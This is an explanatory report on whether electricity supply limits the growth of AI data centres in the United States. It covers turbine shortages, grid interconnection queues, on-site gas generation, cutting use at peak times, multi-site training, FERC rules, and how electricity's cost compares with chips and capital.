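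Gas turbine manufacturers are expanding, but forecasts differ on how much capacity they will add. BloombergNEF's *Global Gas Turbine Manufacturing Outlook* added up the announced plans of 26 companies and found that annual capacity would rise by 35 GW to 102 GW by 2030. Luckow expects an increase of only about 30%, which would bring capacity to about 87 GW from the same starting point. Jefferies expects capacity of 87 GW and demand of 129 GW by 2028.

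New assembly halls won't shorten the wait for turbines if parts are missing. Few suppliers can cast the hottest blades in a large turbine, which are single crystals of metal because the boundaries between crystals would weaken at high temperature. BloombergNEF names these blades as a possible bottleneck, along with large forgings, special alloys, generators and skilled workers. Smaller turbines derived from jet engines use some of the same parts as aircraft, so their makers compete with the aerospace industry for those parts.

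Some buyers have turned to used turbines. In one sale Reuters describes, two 14.5 MW turbines sold for $12.5 million, while new ones would have cost about $35 million and taken five years to arrive. But there are too few good used turbines to shorten the queue much.

### Why grid studies pile up

American power plants used to get through the connection process much faster. The median plant waited less than 20 months in 2005, according to Works in Progress' *What's really slowing down the AI buildout*. *Queued Up* (Rand, Manderlink and colleagues, 2025) reports that the time from a plant's first application to the start of operation rose from 22 months for plants completed in 2008 to 36 months in 2015 and 55 months in 2024.

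Grid operators traditionally handled applications to connect in order of arrival and charged little for them. Like data-centre developers, many power-plant developers applied in several places at once, because they learned the cost of a connection only from the study. As the wait grew, developers had reason to apply even earlier, before finding a customer or financing, which made the queue longer. Of the capacity that developers applied to connect between 2000 and 2019, only 13% was running by the end of 2024, and 77% had been withdrawn.

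Withdrawals cause further delay because each study depends on the ones before it. Suppose plants A, B and C apply one after another in the same area. The operator finds that A needs a new power line, which A will pay for, and studies B and C as if that line existed. If A withdraws, nobody builds the line and the other two studies are wrong. The operator has to redo B's study, and B may now have to pay for the line. If B then withdraws because of the cost, the operator has to redo C's study as well. Works in Progress describes a 242 MW wind farm that was already running when such a restudy raised its share of grid upgrade costs from $33.5 million to $99 million.

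The studies themselves don't take that long. PJM runs the largest American grid, which stretches from New Jersey to Chicago. In its first group of projects under a new system, the three rounds of the main grid study took an average of 120, 183 and 152 days, about 15 months in total, according to PJM's *Transition Period Interconnection Studies Processing Time and Metrics* (2026). The number of projects fell from 306 in the first round to 130 in the third. But developers who applied in 2022 and 2023 waited years for a study to begin. PJM had stopped reviewing new applications in 2022 while it worked through its backlog, and these developers had to apply again by April 2026.

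PJM and most other operators now study projects in groups that share the cost of upgrades, so one withdrawal disrupts the others less. They also require larger deposits and proof that the developer controls the land. These reforms seem to be working. The national queue shrank from nearly 2,600 GW at the end of 2023 to 1,919 GW in June 2026. Projects that withdrew in the first half of 2026 had spent a median of 21 months in the queue, compared with 40 months in 2024, according to Interconnection.fyi's *Queues Are Healing* (2026). Plants that started operating in that half-year had waited 4.8 years, down from 5.5 years for those completed in 2025.

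That last improvement is less certain than it looks, because the figure covers only plants that finished within six months. Most of them applied around 2021, so it is a poor guide to how long a new application will take. A shorter study also helps less than it used to, because the time after the study has grown. Rand and colleagues found that the median time between signing a connection agreement and starting operation rose from 11 months for plants built in 2007 to 35 months for those built in 2024. In California, solar projects often take more than four years after signing, largely because developers are still looking for buyers, seeking permits or waiting for someone else to finish a transmission line.

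Texas connects new plants faster because its grid operator, ERCOT, lets them connect without waiting for upgrades to the wider network. Developers there sign a connection agreement after about 23 months on average, a year sooner than elsewhere. But ERCOT orders plants to cut their output when the lines are full, so they can't always sell their power. Most developers in other regions prefer to wait for a full connection, which they need to collect payments for being available at peak demand.

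Duplicate and speculative requests also inflate the separate queues for data centres. By October 2025, data centres had asked ERCOT for 143.5 GW of connections, although demand on the whole Texas grid had never exceeded 85.9 GW.

### Building in the United States and China

The United States has built power plants quickly before. Developers completed more than 220 GW of gas plants between 2001 and 2005, or about 44 GW a year. From 2010 to 2024 the country's total capacity grew by only 172 GW, about 12 GW a year. Electricity use had stopped growing in 2007, so utilities had little reason to build more.

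Most of the recent growth came from wind and solar, which grid operators count at less than their full capacity because they may produce little when demand peaks. The grid operator PJM counts solar at 13% of its full capacity, onshore wind at 34%, gas at 78%, coal at 84% and nuclear at 95%, so replacing 1 GW of coal takes about 6.5 GW of solar. CSIS applied PJM's percentages to the whole country and found that the capacity available at peak demand hadn't grown since 2010 and may have fallen. The method is rough because solar is worth more in sunnier regions.

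According to official figures, China added about 430 GW of generating capacity in 2024, two and a half times as much as the United States added in the previous 14 years. More than 80% of China's new capacity was wind and solar, so the difference in dependable supply is smaller, but still large.

With gas, North America is building faster than China. Luckow expects North America to complete 85 GW of gas plants by 2030, about 17 GW a year, while China's gas fleet grows by about 11 GW a year to 2035. Gas supplies only about 3% of China's electricity, so the turbine shortage matters much less there.

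The United States and China can absorb AI's demand for electricity more easily than most other countries. AI data centres worldwide had 30 GW of power capacity at the end of 2025, equal to about 2% of American generating capacity and less than 1% of China's. The same 30 GW would be about 25% of Japan's capacity, 50% of France's and 90% of Britain's, according to Epoch AI's *What you need to know about AI data centers*.

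### How far demand can grow during the wait

A simple formula shows how lead times and demand growth combine. If demand doubles every T years and a power plant takes L years to arrive, demand grows in the meantime by a factor of:

**2^(L ÷ T)**

Something that doubles every year grows 64-fold (2⁶) during a six-year wait. The table gives the result for three growth rates. The first is roughly how fast the capacity of AI data centres has been growing, the second is the growth of their electricity use in 2025, and the third is the IEA's projection to 2030.

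| Wait | Doubling every year | Growing 50% a year | Tripling in five years |
|---|---|---|---|
| Data centre, 2 years | 4 times | 2.3 times | 1.6 times |
| Step-up transformer, 2.8 years | 7 times | 3.1 times | 1.9 times |
| Gas turbine, 4 years | 16 times | 5 times | 2.4 times |
| Power plant in the queue, 4.8 years | 28 times | 7 times | 2.9 times |
| Gas turbine, 6 years | 64 times | 11 times | 3.7 times |
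| Transmission line, 10 years | 1,024 times | 58 times | 9 times |

If the 30 GW of AI capacity at the end of 2025 grew by a factor of 64, it would reach about 1,900 GW at the end of 2031. The world used 28,600 TWh of electricity in 2025, an average of about 3,260 GW, so AI would need 59% of that. AI-focused data centres used an average of 19 GW in 2025, and the same growth from that figure gives about 1,200 GW, or 37% of the world's use. Either way, AI would pass the world's 2025 total within another year and a half.

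Manufacturers couldn't supply 1,900 GW even if AI companies bought every turbine in the world. If production rises steadily from 67 GW in 2026 to the 102 GW BloombergNEF forecasts for 2030, and stays there in 2031, factories will make about 520 GW of turbines over the six years, just over a quarter of that amount. Solar panels and batteries could add a lot more, but hardly enough to supply the rest.

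So annual doubling can't last until 2031. It could last another year or two, because companies are now installing equipment they ordered years ago and can still use spare capacity on the grid. The IEA's projection, which already allows for equipment shortages, implies growth by a factor of only 3.7 over six years, which is much easier to supply.

A factor of 64 also doesn't mean that supply will fall short by that much, because utilities and AI companies order for the demand they expect and place new orders every year. The formula measures how far ahead they have to guess, and small differences in the growth rate matter a lot over such a long wait. A planner who expects demand to double every year will order for a 64-fold increase. If demand doubles every two years instead, it will grow only eightfold, and the planner will have ordered eight times what is needed.

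Epoch AI's *Compute scaling will slow down due to increasing lead times* argues that long waits can slow AI's growth. Companies expand in steps, and larger steps take longer because they require building new data centres and chip factories instead of signing a rental contract. If a company triples its computing with each step and waits for the results before committing to the next, its computing triples every year when a step takes one year, but grows by only about 73% a year when a step takes two.

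### Building for demand that never comes

Turbine manufacturers remember the last bust. American turbine orders collapsed after the early 2000s and stayed low for two decades, and BloombergNEF notes that past busts led to plant closures and bankruptcies. "All of us have gone through at least two recent boom and bust cycles," Tim Holt, a board member of Siemens Energy, told Semafor in March 2025.

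Factories could again have too much capacity soon after the new ones open. Luckow expects the world to add 96 GW of gas plants in 2030 and then about 60 GW a year through the middle of the century. If BloombergNEF is right that factories will be able to make 102 GW a year by then, about 40% of that capacity would be idle when additions fall to 60 GW. BloombergNEF says weaker AI demand, construction delays and cheaper batteries could cause a surplus.

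This helps explain why manufacturers have expanded cautiously while their customers wait for years. The three largest, GE Vernova, Siemens Energy and Mitsubishi Heavy Industries, account for 28 of the 35 GW that BloombergNEF expects, and almost all of that comes from enlarging existing plants. They also ask for payment early. GE Vernova has a contract for nearly 8 GW of equipment for a SoftBank project in Ohio and has already collected more than half the price, although it won't ship much of the equipment before 2028.

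An AI company loses less money by ordering too many turbines than by ordering too few. A new turbine costs $2–2.5 million per megawatt, or up to $2.5 billion per gigawatt. OpenAI's 1.2 GW site in Abilene, Texas, should cost well over $40 billion, or more than $33 billion per gigawatt. Turbines would add less than 8% to the cost of such a site, while a power shortage would leave far more expensive chips idle. AI companies therefore have good reason to reserve more turbines than they expect to use, so turbine orders are a poor guide to how many power plants they will build.

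A power plant also lasts for decades, much longer than the five years or so that an AI server runs. A turbine ordered now may arrive after its buyer has scrapped the servers it is installing today. If AI's demand for power has fallen by then, someone will still have to pay for the plant.

### A forecast from 2024

In 2024 an essay posted online argued that power plants could hold back American AI by the end of 2026. Its reasoning went as follows:

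1. Nvidia would sell an average of 5 million H100s or similar chips a year from 2024 to 2026, and most would go to the United States.
2. Each chip needs about 2 kW, including cooling and other equipment, so 15 million chips need 30 GW.
3. Owners run such expensive chips day and night, so every chip adds to peak demand and requires new power plants.
4. A gas plant takes two to three years to build, so construction of all 30 GW would have to start almost immediately.

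The United States was generating about 500 GW on average, so adding 30 GW would be a 6% increase. Thirty gigawatts was also about six times the capacity the author thought developers planned to complete in 2025.

Several readers objected to the third step. The 500 GW was an average, while the country had more than 1,000 GW of power plants, many of them idle most of the time. A data centre could use them if it shut down during the few hours when everyone else needed the power. Others pointed out that electricity costs so little compared with chips that AI companies could outbid other buyers, or build solar farms with batteries. One reader expected a power shortage to push developers towards methods that need less computing. Another had heard from people in the industry that some cities were already approving fewer data centres because of the grid.

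The estimate of demand was fairly good. If the United States had about 45% of the world's 30 GW of AI capacity at the end of 2025, it had roughly 14 GW, and another doubling would bring that to 27 GW by the end of 2026. The assumption about construction was too optimistic, since just getting a turbine now takes four to six years.

Even so, American data centres kept growing quickly. Some of the extra power came from existing plants, as the readers had predicted. Utilities have also postponed closing coal plants, which the essay had suggested, and some AI companies have installed their own generators. When xAI opened its Memphis data centre in 2024, it could reportedly draw only 8 MW from the grid, so it brought in 422 MW of gas turbines.

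The essay was right that power would become scarce, but wrong to assume that every new chip needed a new power plant. Most delays so far have been in places such as Northern Virginia and central Ohio, where the grid can't deliver enough power to new sites. Spare capacity will help less from now on. CSIS argues that the country has effectively none left at peak demand, though many plants still stand idle at other times. Further growth depends more on new plants, or on data centres that can use less power at those peaks.

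## Ways to get power sooner or need less from the grid

AI companies that can't wait for a grid connection mostly turn to gas generators on their own land, which could supply 15–27 GW to data centres by 2030. Reducing data centres' electricity use when the grid is most strained costs much less and could free more power. If new data centres cut their yearly use by 0.25% in this way, the existing American grid might have room for 76 GW of them. Data centres have rarely agreed to such cuts, and federal regulators are still working out what they would get in return.

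### Generating power on site

A data centre with its own power plant needs a gas supply and an air permit, but it can open before the utility finishes a large grid connection. Engineers call this kind of plant "behind the meter" because its electricity doesn't pass through the utility's meter.

Developers can choose between several kinds of generator. Many small gas turbines are converted jet engines, light enough to move by truck and quick to start. Piston engines burn gas in cylinders, and a developer can install dozens and add more as the site grows. Fuel cells make electricity by reacting gas with oxygen without burning it, so they emit little of the pollution that burning causes. Small turbines and engines usually burn more gas per kilowatt-hour than a large power plant, which uses the exhaust heat from its gas turbine to make steam for a second turbine. AI developers can accept the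 higher fuel bill because electricity is a small part of their costs.

The best-known example is xAI's first data centre in Memphis, which came online at 140 MW in 122 days, according to Ostrovsky. Delivery of a new small turbine takes 1.5 to 3 years, so xAI almost certainly used turbines that someone already owned. Other companies can do the same only while idle turbines are available to rent or buy. Epoch AI's *Could decentralized training solve AI’s power problem?* notes that Meta also ran the first stage of a site on its own generators.

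A data centre that relies on its own generators needs more capacity than it uses. Suppose it uses 100 MW and buys 20 MW engines. Five engines cover the demand, but a sixth has to be ready in case one breaks down, and another will often be out of service for maintenance. The site therefore buys seven, or 40% more capacity than it uses. A public grid needs a smaller margin because hundreds of plants share reserves and rarely fail at the same time. The IEA calculates that reliable on-site gas power requires 30–70% more capacity than the data centre's demand.

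Even with the spares, turbines for a 1 GW site would cost only $2.6–4.3 billion, or 8–13% of the cost per gigawatt of OpenAI's site in Abilene. Getting the turbines is harder than paying for them, because they are in short supply and spares add to the number each site needs. The IEA therefore doubts that on-site generation is a faster route to power for data centres at scale.

The research firm Cleanview found that a third of planned American data centres would generate their own power, mostly from gas (Marshall, 2026, *Data centers’ share of US electricity seen doubling by 2030*). But the IEA found from satellite images that land clearing or construction had begun at only about a fifth of the on-site gas projects in the United States.

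The IEA's estimate of 15–27 GW of on-site gas by 2030 allows for many failures, but it may still overstate how much demand the gas could serve. If the estimate refers to the generators' capacity, some of that capacity would be needed as spares, and the rest would serve only 9 to 21 GW of demand. In the IEA's main scenario, the world's data centres add about 120 GW of capacity by 2030, so on-site gas would cover at most a little over a fifth of the growth, and possibly less than a tenth.

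Very large sites also need a large gas pipeline, which takes time to permit and build. Most owners treat their generators as a stopgap and eventually want a grid connection. xAI now runs its first Memphis site on grid power when demand is low and uses its own generators at peak times. A site that can do this is much easier for a utility to connect.

### Using less power at peak times

Utilities build enough plants and lines for the hour of highest demand, which may come on one very hot afternoon or freezing morning. Much of that equipment is idle for the rest of the year. The Rock Springs gas plant in Maryland, for example, runs only when local demand peaks. Each year it generates about 2% of what it could, and it has about 800 MW of spare capacity.

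A data centre that cuts back when demand peaks can run on existing grid equipment, whereas the utility has to build more for one that always runs at full power, because its whole demand adds to the peak. Suppose a grid can supply 100 GW, and demand exceeds 90 GW in only 40 hours a year, when it averages 95 GW. New data centres that use 10 GW could run at full power in the other 8,720 hours. In those 40 hours they would have to cut their use by 5 GW on average, or 200 GWh in total. That is 0.23% of the 87,600 GWh they would use if they ran at full power all year.

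At Duke University, Norris, Profeta and colleagues (2025), in *Rethinking Load Growth*, did this calculation for 22 grid areas with 95% of the country's peak demand. They added the same new demand to every hour of the year and let the new customers cut back whenever the total would have exceeded the peak that planners had already prepared for. Then they looked for the largest addition that kept the cuts below a chosen share of the new customers' maximum annual use:

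| Annual use given up | Room for new demand | Of which in PJM | Average length of a cut |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.25% | 76 GW | 13.3 GW | 1.7 hours |
| 0.5% | 98 GW | 17.8 GW | 2.1 hours |
| 1% | 126 GW | 23.6 GW | 2.5 hours |

Giving up 0.25% equals shutting down completely for 22 hours a year. In practice the cuts would be smaller and more frequent, because in nearly 90% of the affected hours the new customers could keep at least half their power.

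The 76 GW is more than American data centres are likely to need this decade, since Smith and colleagues' forecast implies that the centres' average demand will grow by about 52 GW between 2024 and 2030. But the 76 GW is an upper estimate, mainly because Norris and colleagues left out the limits of transmission lines. A plant with spare capacity can't supply a data centre if the lines between them are full, and full lines have caused many of the delays in Northern Virginia and central Ohio.

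The calculation also leaves out how long power plants take to start and how quickly they can change output. Some of the spare capacity is unavailable because owners have to shut plants down for maintenance, usually in spring and autumn. PJM ran short in October 2026, when unusually warm weather coincided with planned maintenance, according to T&D World's *Largest US Grid Operator PJM Triggers 'Maximum Gen Alert'*. If data centres used the spare capacity in months of low demand, owners would have less time for repairs.

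Norris and colleagues warn against concluding that the country can manage without new plants and lines. The grid operator PJM, for example, expects data centres to add 30 GW to its peak demand between 2024 and 2030, but it would have room for less than 24 GW even if they gave up 1% of their use.

### How data centres can cut back, and why they resist

An operator can postpone work that nobody is waiting for, such as training, or send it to a data centre in another region. It can run the chips at a lower voltage and speed, which saves power but slows the work, or cool the building in advance and then turn the cooling down for an hour or two. Norris and colleagues quote an EPRI estimate that cooling takes 30–40% of the electricity in data centres generally. Efficient AI sites have much less to gain, because cooling and electrical losses together account for less than 13% of the electricity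 in American AI facilities.

A site with batteries or generators can switch to its own power instead of slowing its chips. The Department of Energy estimates that the United States has more than 35 GW of unused backup generators in data centres and elsewhere, but running them for longer adds to air pollution nearby.

Researchers at Lawrence Berkeley National Laboratory found in 2012 that data centres could typically cut their power use by 10% within 6 to 15 minutes. Google has since postponed non-urgent computing when grids were under strain in Oregon, Nebraska, the American Southeast, Europe and Taiwan. In October 2024 EPRI began a programme of demonstrations with technology companies and utilities, and start-ups such as Emerald AI are writing software to control the cuts. The Berkeley and Google results are better evidence for ordinary data centres than for AI sites, because an ordinary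 data centre runs thousands of unrelated jobs and can pause the least urgent, while all the chips at a large AI site may be working on one model.

Operators should welcome the trade, because a site that connects a year earlier gains 8,760 hours of computing, enough to make up for about 400 years of cuts at 22 hours a year. But until recently utilities mostly offered money for cutting back rather than an earlier connection, and the payments were too small to matter. A 1 GW site can run about 500,000 H100s, which together earn $750,000 to $1.5 million an hour at rental prices of $1.50 to $3 per chip. Operators also promise their customers uninterrupted service and pay penalties if they fail to provide it. In a building with many tenants, the landlord would have to get all of them to agree and then divide the payment between them.

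Inference is a more lasting obstacle. Training can wait for two hours, but chatbot users won't, so the operator would need spare chips in another region to answer them. EPRI estimated in 2024 that inference accounts for about 60% of the energy a model uses in a year and training for 30–40%. If inference keeps growing faster than training, a smaller share of AI's work will be easy to postpone. Operators also can't be sure that the cuts will stay at 22 hours, which is an average across many grids. A utility whose new plants were late might need far more.

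Some utilities now offer flexible customers faster connections instead of payments. Since 2022, ERCOT, the Texas grid operator, has let large customers apply as flexible users if they want to connect within two years, and California's Pacific Gas and Electric has a similar programme. These offers suit AI companies much better than payments, because getting power early is worth far more to them than a lower electricity bill.

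### Batteries and second-by-second swings

AI sites also have sharp swings in power demand that ordinary factories and offices don't. In a training run, thousands of chips calculate at the same time and then pause together to exchange results, so the power they draw rises and falls with each step. The IEA reports repeated swings of more than 50% of a site's rated capacity within a second. At a 1 GW site, that is more than 500 MW, comparable to a large power plant repeatedly switching off and on.

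Turbines can't follow such changes, and any mismatch between supply and demand pushes the grid's frequency away from its normal value. The swings are even harder to handle at a site with only its own generators, because it has no large grid to absorb them.

A battery between the chips and the power supply can smooth the swings. It charges when the chips pause and discharges when they start again, so demand on the generators stays nearly constant. The battery has to deliver a lot of power but doesn't need to store much energy. Supplying 500 MW for one second takes 139 kWh, about as much as the batteries of two electric cars hold. Powering the same 1 GW site through an average power cut of 1.7 hours could take 1.7 million kWh, about 12,000 times as much.

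The IEA expects data centres to have 20–25 GW of batteries by 2030. Whether these will also help at peak times depends on how many hours they last, which a figure in gigawatts doesn't show. At least one operator has signed an agreement for the biggest battery project ever by stored energy, four times the size of the previous largest.

### Training one model at several sites

A developer that can't get several gigawatts in one place could divide a training run between smaller sites. The most straightforward method is data parallelism, which repeats the same steps throughout the run:

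1. Every site holds a complete copy of the model and takes a share of the next batch of text, in proportion to its computing capacity.
2. Each site works out how every number inside the model should change to improve its predictions. These corrections are called gradients, and there is one for each of the model's internal numbers, or parameters.
3. The sites send each other their gradients and combine them.
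4. Each site applies the combined gradients to its own copy, so that all the copies stay identical.

The sites therefore have to exchange as many numbers as the model contains, once for every batch. Jaime Sevilla and Anton Troynikov studied for Epoch AI whether this is practical for a 10 GW training run. They chose 23 gas plants in the eastern half of the United States, each with 300–800 MW to spare, and imagined a data centre beside each one, with 4,800 km of optical fibre linking the sites.

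Sevilla and Troynikov's model has 72 trillion parameters and trains for about 100 days on 2,000 trillion tokens. Larger batches mean fewer exchanges, but they estimate that increasing the batch size beyond 1.1 billion tokens adds little to what the model learns. At that size, the run has about 1.8 million batches, one every 4.8 seconds. They allowed 5% of that time, roughly a quarter of a second, for each exchange.

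At 16 bits per parameter, each link carries about 1.15 × 10¹⁵ bits per exchange. A connection of 6 petabits (6 × 10¹⁵ bits) per second sends them in 0.19 seconds, and the signal takes another 0.024 seconds to travel through 4,800 km of fibre. The total of about 0.22 seconds is just within the allowance. Even if the chips sat idle during every exchange, the run would take only five days longer.

Such a link would have 30 times the capacity of MAREA, a major transatlantic cable. Laying the fibre would cost about $290 million and the switches $120 million, which together would add less than 0.2% to the roughly $240 billion cost of the buildings and servers.

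The ordinary internet is far too slow for this. Over a 10-gigabit-per-second business connection, each exchange would take 32 hours instead of a fifth of a second. Developers who train models over the internet use methods that send much less data, and their runs are growing about 20-fold a year, but Epoch AI thinks these developers are unlikely to gather as much computing power as the leading companies this decade.

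Companies have already tried the basic method on a smaller scale. Google DeepMind has trained models across several campuses, and Nvidia tested it with a 340-billion-parameter model at two data centres 1,000 km apart. Microsoft plans to link its large AI sites, including Fairwater in Wisconsin, for the same purpose. Nobody has shown that it works with 23 sites and a model 200 times larger than Nvidia's, so the claim that it would work at that scale is based on calculation.

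The choice of power plants is the weakest part of the design. Sevilla and Troynikov themselves doubt that these particular plants could spare so much capacity, and use them only to show that power is available in many places. Plants like Rock Springs are held in reserve for peak demand, when a data centre next door would have to use less power. Each update finishes only when the slowest site does, so reducing power at one site could slow the other 22 unless the developer shifted work between them. More links also mean more failures, and fibre that crosses many states needs many permits.

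Companies also have a reason to prefer one big site even where the network is fast enough to split training. A future training method might need more communication than long-distance links can carry, while a single site can run any method that works across many. Sevilla and Troynikov expect developers to build the largest sites they can and to split training only when they have no alternative. Splitting a run makes its power easier to find, because many utilities can supply a few hundred megawatts and hardly any can supply 10 GW, but it doesn't reduce the run's power use.

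### Solar, nuclear, other countries and orbit

Solar panels are quick to install, and a site that never connects to the grid avoids the studies that take up much of a normal solar project's five years. But the site also needs enough batteries to run all night. A 100 MW data centre uses 2,400 MWh a day. In a sunny place, panels produce about a quarter of their rated power on average, so the site needs 400 MW of panels. If they supply it directly for eight hours, batteries have to cover the other 16, which takes 1,600 MWh of storage. Grid batteries typically run for about four hours at full power, so storing that much takes 400 MW of them. A few cloudy days would still empty them. Solar power is therefore more useful for saving gas than for replacing the generators at a data centre that has to run constantly.

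Many technology companies instead sign contracts to buy the output of solar and wind farms elsewhere on the grid. These contracts help pay for new plants, but the data centre still needs a full grid connection and draws power from the grid at night.

Nuclear power is steady enough, but restarting and upgrading American reactors would add only about 5 GW, a third of the low end of the IEA's estimate for on-site gas. New reactors will hardly help before the mid-2030s. A developer can get nuclear power sooner by building next to a running reactor, but this diverts electricity that other customers were using, and someone has to replace it.

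Building data centres abroad works for individual projects, especially for inference, but few countries could take a large share of the growth. The AI capacity that existed at the end of 2025 would use about half as much electricity as France generates if it ran constantly. Gulf states have gas and money, but war has made the region riskier. Epoch AI judged in April 2026 that a long crisis in the Strait of Hormuz could slow data-centre construction and disrupt Gulf investment in AI. The IEA reports that data centres have been targets in conflict zones.

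Data centres in orbit supply no significant AI capacity. Satellites in a suitable orbit have sunlight almost all the time, but in a vacuum they can lose heat only by radiating it. A radiator panel at 27°C emits roughly 800 watts per square metre, counting both sides, so a 1 GW data centre would need more than a square kilometre of radiators and an even larger area of solar panels.

### Federal rules for connecting large users

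In the United States, FERC regulates transmission between states, while each state regulates retail sales. A large data centre falls under both, because it is a retail customer that can draw as much power from the transmission grid as a city. Most grid operators had no clear rules for such customers.

In October 2025 Energy Secretary Chris Wright told FERC to consider national rules for users above 20 MW. FERC asked for comments on whether those that agree to cut back should move through grid studies faster, possibly within 60 days, and whether they should pay the full cost of the upgrades they need.

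FERC dealt first with data centres built beside power plants in PJM's region. In December 2025 it ordered PJM to offer new transmission services to customers willing to limit what they take from the grid. One is an interim service for customers waiting for upgrades. Another guarantees a fixed amount of grid power, and the customer's own plant must cover the rest. A third supplies grid power only when there is some to spare. In June 2026 FERC largely upheld the order and clarified that customers with their own generators behind the meter could also use these services, according to National Law Review's *FERC Takes Further Action on Co-Located Load* (2026).

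On the same day, 18 June, FERC ordered all six regional grid operators under its authority to justify their rules for large users or propose better ones. Texas is exempt because FERC has no authority over its grid. The orders cover how operators study applications, who pays for upgrades, how to treat customers with their own generation, what service to offer flexible customers, and how to study power plants built to serve a large user nearby. They generally apply to new sites of 50 MW or more. Foley & Lardner's *FERC Issues Six Tailored “Show Cause” Orders to Accelerate Large Load Interconnection* points out that the orders changed no rules by themselves. FERC left retail prices and the approval of power plants to the states.

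This division of authority has already stopped one plan for flexible data centres. PJM wanted to let large users connect without bringing new power plants if they agreed to cut their use before a grid emergency. On 9 October 2026 FERC rejected the plan because it would have intruded on the states' authority over retail customers and appeared to discriminate against large ones. It also rejected PJM's rules for users that bring their own capacity. It approved only a registry of sites of 50 MW or more, which will record their location, expected growth rate and power supply.

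The new transmission services approach the same goal differently, because the customer chooses a limited service and FERC clearly has authority over transmission. They are part of a larger proposal that PJM filed on 16 November. The Vanguard USA's *PJM Files Fast Energization Plan for Large Loads at FERC* reports that PJM wants to study new data centres and new power plants together in a 12-month process, which PJM says should be twice as fast as the present one. Howland's (2026) *Grid operators file closely watched large load interconnection reforms at FERC* reports that the other operators' proposals deal with flexible demand, users that bring their own capacity, and clearer costs.

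If FERC agrees, PJM will offer the new services from March 2027, but it doesn't expect to take the first applications for the combined study until late November 2027. A data centre that applies then would get its results around the end of 2028, and any new lines or substations it needs would take longer.

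## Whether power is the limit that binds

Power is the binding limit for some AI companies in some places, but probably not for AI computing worldwide. Memory for AI chips is scarce everywhere, and spending on data centres has reached almost $1 trillion a year, so if AI companies had more electricity, they would soon be short of chips or money instead. A shortage of computing also slows AI progress less than it slows data centre construction, because developers keep learning to get more out of the same chips.

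A data centre needs power, chips and money together, so the scarcest of them sets the pace:

**new AI capacity = the least that power, chips or money will allow**

Suppose that in a given year there is enough power for 15 GW of new data centres, factories can make chips for 17 GW, and investors will pay for 20 GW. Companies then open 15 GW, and power is the binding limit. If there were enough power for 25 GW, they would open only 17 GW, because the chips would run out. So we have to ask both whether power is the binding limit and how much AI would grow with more power before it reached the next limit.

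### The case that power binds

In a podcast interview in late 2025, Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, said that the company was short of places to plug in chips and could end up with chips sitting in stock. He said he lacked "warm shells", the industry's term for finished buildings with power and cooling. A grid connection can delay such a building, but so can cooling equipment or a shortage of electricians, so unused chips would be consistent with a binding power limit but wouldn't prove there is one.

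In a CSIS paper on electricity supply that March, McGeady, Majkut and colleagues (2025) made the broader claim that electricity was the most acutely binding limit on American computing. They wrote that the largest cloud companies couldn't get enough of it to run the chips they already had. Their evidence is mostly how developers behave. Some wait up to seven years for power in Northern Virginia. Others go to Louisiana and Mississippi, which had almost no data-centre capacity and have recently attracted projects of several gigawatts. In Memphis, xAI rented mobile generators, although they cost far more to run than a large power plant. These choices show that developers care more about getting power early than about getting it cheaply, and that those who will move or pay more can often find it.

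Company heads say much the same. Works in Progress' *Why American data centers can't plug in* (2026) quotes Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, who said that every future data centre will be "power-limited", and OpenAI's Sam Altman, who told Congress that the abundance of energy will limit the abundance of AI. Both men would benefit if governments approved power projects faster. According to Stonepeak's *The Grid Can't Wait and Neither Can America*, Microsoft has disclosed $80 billion of cloud orders that it can't fill because of power constraints. These unfilled orders are better evidence than the executives' predictions, although Stonepeak also has an interest because it invests in infrastructure.

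Other evidence is less clear. Wood Mackenzie reports that the pipeline of new projects is slowing. A shortage of power could explain this, but so could nervous lenders or fewer speculative applications. Morgan Stanley has forecast that American data centres could be 44 GW short of electricity within three years, according to IEEE ComSoc's *China vs U.S*. The shortfall depends on how many chips reach the market, so it would be smaller if chips or money ran short first.

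If power were holding back AI on a large scale, many chips would probably be sitting unused. Chipmakers had sold the equivalent of about 20 million H100s by the end of 2025, according to Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026). About 16 million of them were running by then if a chip takes three months to go from sale to operation, or about 12 million if it takes six. The other 4 to 8 million would need roughly 6 to 12 GW, at the 1.5 kW per chip implied by the estimate of 30 GW for all AI data centres.

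Ordinary installation time could explain most of that gap, because sales are growing so fast that a large share of all chips is always new. The cloud company CoreWeave needed about three months to install its equipment in early 2025, and only weeks by the end of the year. The three and six months are also assumptions, so they don't show how many chips were waiting for power.

### What electricity adds to the cost

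Anson Ho, Yafah Edelman, Josh You and Jean-Stanislas Denain argue in *Is almost everyone wrong about America's AI power problem?* (Epoch AI, December 2025) that power is less of a bottleneck than most people think. Electricity is a small part of an AI data centre's cost, so the owner can afford to pay more for a supply that arrives sooner.

The size of that part is easy to estimate for a site that uses 1 GW all year:

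1. Using 1 GW for 8,760 hours takes 8.76 million MWh.
2. At an assumed price of $60 per MWh, that costs about $530 million.
3. OpenAI's site in Abilene costs at least $33 billion per gigawatt.
4. Spread evenly over five years, roughly the working life of an AI server, $33 billion comes to about $6.7 billion a year.

| Yearly cost of 1 GW | Electricity at $60 per MWh | Electricity at $120 per MWh |
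|---|---|---|
| Buildings and equipment | $6.7 billion | $6.7 billion |
| Electricity | $0.5 billion | $1.1 billion |
| Total | $7.2 billion | $7.7 billion |
| Electricity's share | 7% | 14% |

Doubling the price of electricity would raise the yearly cost by about 7%. For the yearly cost to double, the price would have to rise almost 15-fold, to about $880 per MWh.

The estimate simplifies by assuming that the whole site lasts five years, though buildings and transformers last much longer than servers. Even if everything lasted ten years, doubling the electricity price would add only about 14% to the total cost. The estimate also leaves out interest, staff and repairs, and including them would make electricity's share smaller.

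OpenAI's spending gives a rough check on electricity's share of computing costs. The company reportedly paid $16 billion for cloud computing in 2025, while its capacity grew from 0.6 to 1.9 GW. If its capacity averaged between 1.1 and 1.25 GW over the year, it paid $13–14 billion per gigawatt, including the cloud companies' other costs and profit. Electricity at $60 per MWh would be about 4% of that, or nearly 6% if OpenAI's capacity figures count only the computing equipment and not cooling.

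American power generation has barely grown for decades, but Ostrovsky argues that this doesn't mean the country can't build. After inflation, the price of electricity has stayed roughly flat since the early 2000s, and it should have risen if supply had been falling short of demand. This rules out one reason for pessimism, though it doesn't show how fast utilities can start building again.

### Why money can't always buy time

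Waiting for power costs a company far more than the electricity itself. If the equipment for a 1 GW site is ready but the power isn't, the equipment loses about $560 million in value each month, more than a year of electricity for the site would cost. Companies try to avoid this loss by taking delivery of chips only when a building is nearly finished, but they still lose revenue while they wait for power.

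The cost argument is convincing about price, because an AI company will pay double for electricity if that gets a site running a month earlier. It applies to long waits only where paying more brings power sooner. Paying more often does, for example when a company buys used turbines or rents generators.

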